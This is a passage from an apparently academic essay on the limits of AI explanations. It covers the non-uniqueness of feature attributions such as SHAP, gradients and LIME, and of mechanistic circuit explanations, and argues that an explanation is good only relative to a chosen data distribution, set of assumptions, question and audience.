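Z is a distribution of changes to the case, which defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ measures how badly g matches f after the change ξ. The methods differ only in Z and ℓ. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the case, and the plain gradient is the limit as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients multiplies the whole case by a random number between 0 and 1, and Gradient × Input is the limit as that number approaches 1. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off. This fits what Krishna and colleagues measured on the COMPAS data. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other.

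Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any function in G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(f, G). This follows from the definition of d, because every function in G has an error of at least d(f, G) at some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

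Suppose f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, and G is the set of straight lines. The line with the smallest maximum error is y = ½. It is off by at most ½, so d is ½. The tangent at x = 0.5 is y = x − 0.25. It is off by at most 0.01 between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, but by 2.25 at x = −1.

The theorem doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood matters to anyone. It is also trivial when G contains f, because d is then 0. Once someone has chosen the neighbourhood, the class and the measure of error, the best explanation can be calculated, but f does not determine those choices. For example, an applicant who could earn another £1,000 and one who could earn another £15,000 need approximations over different ranges.

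The gradient is unique and depends only on the model and the case, so a defender of a context-free standard might choose the smallest possible neighbourhood and call the gradient the explanation. But to say which feature matters most, we have to compare slopes measured in different units. Ana's slopes are 1 per thousand pounds and −15 per missed payment, so her missed payment looks more important. If the bank recorded income in units of £100,000, the slope for income would be 100 and the order would reverse. In a decision tree, whose output changes only in jumps, the gradient is zero for almost every case, which is accurate but doesn't help explain the output.

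Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They list five choices that can determine a method's scores: what it means for a feature to be absent, what reference to compare the case with, what path to follow between the two, which changes count as local, and what quantity to pass back through a network's layers.

### What a SHAP score leaves open

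The conversion from −10 to a slope of 1 worked because the bank's formula is linear. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no similar conversion works in general for any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method treats each function as if it were a separate model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

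Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours, g₀ or g₁, the output shows when one feature changes by up to δ. For example, g₀ may rise and g₁ fall. She looks at the attribution and decides by any rule she likes. Let her specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that behave like g₀, that she answers g₀, and let her sensitivity be the same for g₁. The theorem says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

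Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1.

The theorem assumes that the baseline sometimes takes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the case be x = 0.1. The model f(x) = x has an average of 0, so its score is 0.1. A second model equals 0.2 − x between −0.1 and 0.3, and we choose its values outside that range so that its average is also 0. Its output at 0.1 is 0.1, so it gets the same score, although it falls around the case while the first model rises. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a model exists for every local behaviour and every score.

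This result concerns the worst case. It doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates anything or that it fails for every trained network. It also doesn't apply to linear models, or to gradients, which can be used to answer questions about small enough changes perfectly. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem shows what we can't learn from methods that do.

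Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst case is typical by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

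They recommend testing the model directly on altered inputs. If we know a limit on how steeply the output can change, we can try enough inputs to detect any change that matters. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, more than 90 percent of the time, whether changes of up to 5 percent in ten features can move the output by more than 1 percent. Once the user has stated her question exactly and assumed such a limit, the answer depends only on the model.

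### What the user already knows about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. A user begins with a class of functions that she thinks the model might be. The prediction for x₀ leaves her with the functions that agree with it, F_predict. The explanation leaves her with a smaller or equal set, F_explain. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if, for a large enough random sample S of other cases,

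Pr(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0

In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a pattern of predictions on the sample that was possible before.

If a user knows that the model is linear, she can work out the whole model from one prediction and the gradient at x₀, the case being explained. If the model may also have tiny wiggles, she learns nothing from the gradient, because a wiggle at x₀ can give it any slope without affecting the predictions elsewhere. SHAP scores are informative if she knows that the model is a decision tree of limited depth, but not if the tree could have any depth. A SHAP score depends on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep enough tree can make any predictions on the sample without changing the SHAP scores, by enclosing each case in a tiny box that avoids x₀'s feature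 values.

Whether SHAP is informative also depends on the data distribution, even when the functions and the formula for SHAP stay the same. For example, if the data fill a whole grid, SHAP is informative about functions of two features that are constant on each square of the grid. But if the two features are always equal, so that all the data lie on the diagonal, SHAP is uninformative about those functions whose average is zero. This is because SHAP also uses the model's outputs off the diagonal, which we can change to produce the required scores without altering any prediction that users will see.

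This definition is lenient, since it counts an explanation as informative if it has any chance of ruling anything out. But it is also strict. If the model could be any continuous function, the statement that Ana would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 counts as uninformative, because a random sample has no chance of containing exactly that application. Yet if she is about to earn exactly £45,000 and nothing else changes, the statement tells her just what she wants to know. A guarantee that no smaller change would have been enough does count as informative, since it covers a whole region of cases.

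### 45,543 readings of a tiny network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers can look for a network's actual computation instead of fitting a simple function to its outputs, but they can still find more than one answer. Méloux and colleagues tested this on a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to try every circuit from inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed.

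They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. In an invented example, a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.2 as "on", and AND if we count only activity above 0.7. They accepted a reading of a circuit if its gates were consistent with the activity throughout the circuit. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 accepted readings, for a total of 45,543 across all circuits.

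Starting from an algorithm instead did not solve the problem. The researchers took two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each. Even when they tested each match by intervening on both the algorithm and the network, 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off at about four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit also left more than one explanation.

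The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different groups of neurons as two incompatible explanations. The counts also come from toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. But researchers use the same kind of tests on language models, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models to show why.

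### Matching any algorithm to any network

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind tests of whether an algorithm matches a network. The theory is meant to prevent "just-so" stories unrelated to how the network works. One step of an algorithm is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map φ to translate a layer's activity into new coordinates, one or more of which stand for that step. They run the network on two inputs, replace those coordinates in the first run with their values from the second, translate back and let the network finish. If the algorithm gives the same output after the corresponding swap, the match passes the test.

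Most researchers, including those who matched small causal models to Alpaca, allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the coordinates. The theory doesn't require this, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without some such restriction the test can't distinguish between algorithms for the same task. For any network that solves the task and any algorithm for it, there is a map φ with which the match passes for every swap.

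They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- Every layer can lead to every output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Because each input produces a different pattern of activity, a complex enough map can identify the input from the pattern, compute the value of the algorithm's step and put it in one coordinate. The other coordinates keep the rest of the information. After a swap, the map translates the new coordinates into activity that makes the remaining layers give the required output. Since the map itself computes the algorithm's steps, the match gives no evidence about how the network produces its output.

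Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. They tried to match Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to an algorithm for identifying the indirect object. The algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. With a powerful non-linear map, they got near-perfect matches even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With a linear map, the match improved during training roughly as the model did.

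The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and researchers may be unable to find it. One algorithm for a simpler task stayed at about 50 percent with every map Sutter and colleagues tried. When they tested a map for the indirect-object task on names that were not in its training data, it did badly. Testing on new inputs can therefore expose some empty matches. But they admit that they can't justify their inclination to trust the linear map. That inclination is right only if the network encodes the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that networks encode some things, such as the days of the week, in other ways.

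### Stating the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu checked whether ten well-known papers stated the assumptions needed for their causal claims to follow from their evidence. None had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed some of them, and four stated none. Lin and Liu then had two people classify 30 papers, and they again found no such section. This larger audit is weak evidence, because the two people worked from abstracts and basic details and could not have seen a section in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about what counted as a partial statement.

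The missing assumptions can matter. Researchers found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, by replacing activity in parts of the network and watching the output change. To conclude that the network normally uses those parts, we have to assume that the replacement didn't activate a route that is usually dormant. A year later, other researchers showed that this kind of replacement can activate dormant routes. Lin and Liu point to economics, where researchers still argue about causes but expect one another to state the assumptions behind a causal claim, so that critics know what to challenge.

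### Explainability as a relation

In all these results, many explanations pass until somebody adds a restriction. We can write the restrictions into the definition:

e is a good explanation of f relative to (D, A, Q, U)

D is the data distribution, A the assumptions, Q the question and U the audience.

| Term | Why the definition needs it |
|---|---|
| Model f | Two models can agree on every recorded case but respond differently when one input changes. |
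| Data distribution D | Günther and colleagues: SHAP is informative when the data fill the grid but not when they lie on the diagonal. |
| Assumptions A | Méloux and colleagues: thousands of readings pass the same test. Sutter and colleagues: without limits on the map, every algorithm for the task passes. |
| Question Q | Han and colleagues: no simple explanation fits every neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues: a SHAP score can't answer a question about local changes. |
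| Audience U | None of these theorems requires it. |

These results apply only to explanations that leave something out. A complete copy of f is correct in every neighbourhood and doesn't depend on which question is asked. Counting such a copy as an explanation gives the only context-free definition to which the theorems don't apply, and it is close to Erasmus and colleagues' view that a list of the weights is already an explanation. But this definition makes every model equally explainable, so it doesn't help anyone choose between a rule list and a large network. If we want an explanation shorter than the model, we have to decide what to leave out.

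The audience matters to the definition only if we add a premise about what explanations are for. If an explanation must give its recipient new information, then people who know different things need different explanations. Günther and colleagues describe a user who already knows that the model is linear with a slope of 1 for every feature. She learns nothing from the gradient, though a user who didn't know this would learn a great deal. Someone who wants to keep people out of the definition can state the class of possible models as an assumption without saying who holds it.

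That is harder to do with the requirement that people understand the explanation. Han and colleagues take the class G of interpretable functions as given, and in their examples it contains the linear ones. But which functions are interpretable depends on the reader. If G contains f for one reader but not for another, the no-free-lunch theorem applies only for the second. Researchers therefore have to learn what belongs in G by testing readers, in experiments like those on apartment prices.

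### Relative but not arbitrary

A property can be relative and still be objective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h, her speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Her speed has no value until we choose a reference point, but then anyone can measure it and get the same result. Similarly, people who agree on the neighbourhood, the class of simple functions and the measure of error can calculate how good an explanation is, whatever they think of it.

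This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the theorems that one explanation is as good as another, but the comparison with speed fails in two ways. We can convert the passenger's speed from one frame to the other by adding the speed of the train. We could similarly convert Ana's SHAP score into a slope for a linear model, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for richer models the score does not constrain the slope at all. People who ask different questions may therefore be unable to translate each other's answers without going back to the model.

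The other difference is that assumptions can be false, while a frame of reference can at worst be inconvenient. For example, a network might not encode information linearly, or a model's output might change faster than assumed. A user is free to choose her question, but she needs evidence for her assumptions. Even if a researcher correctly reports that an explanation holds "relative to" a false assumption, nobody should rely on that statement.

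### When extra explanations do no harm

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that having many explanations is not a problem. Physicists can describe a pendulum's motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's. The two use different quantities but predict the same results for every experiment, so physicists use whichever is easier. Likewise, if all the explanations that survive our tests agree about predictions and interventions, choosing between them makes no practical difference.

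Physicists can meet that condition by proving that the two descriptions agree, but this fails for the two models with a SHAP score of 0.1, because increasing the feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's. An applicant who relied on the wrong model would make her position worse.

The XOR network falls in between. Suppose one perfect circuit includes a certain neuron and another doesn't. Both match the network's output on all four inputs, so a developer who wants a smaller network can safely keep either circuit and delete the rest. But suppose she wants to know what would happen if that neuron failed while the rest of the network kept running. She would expect the output to change based on the first circuit, but not based on the second. The test both circuits passed can't settle this because it removed everything outside the circuit, so she has to switch the neuron off in the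 full network and check the output.
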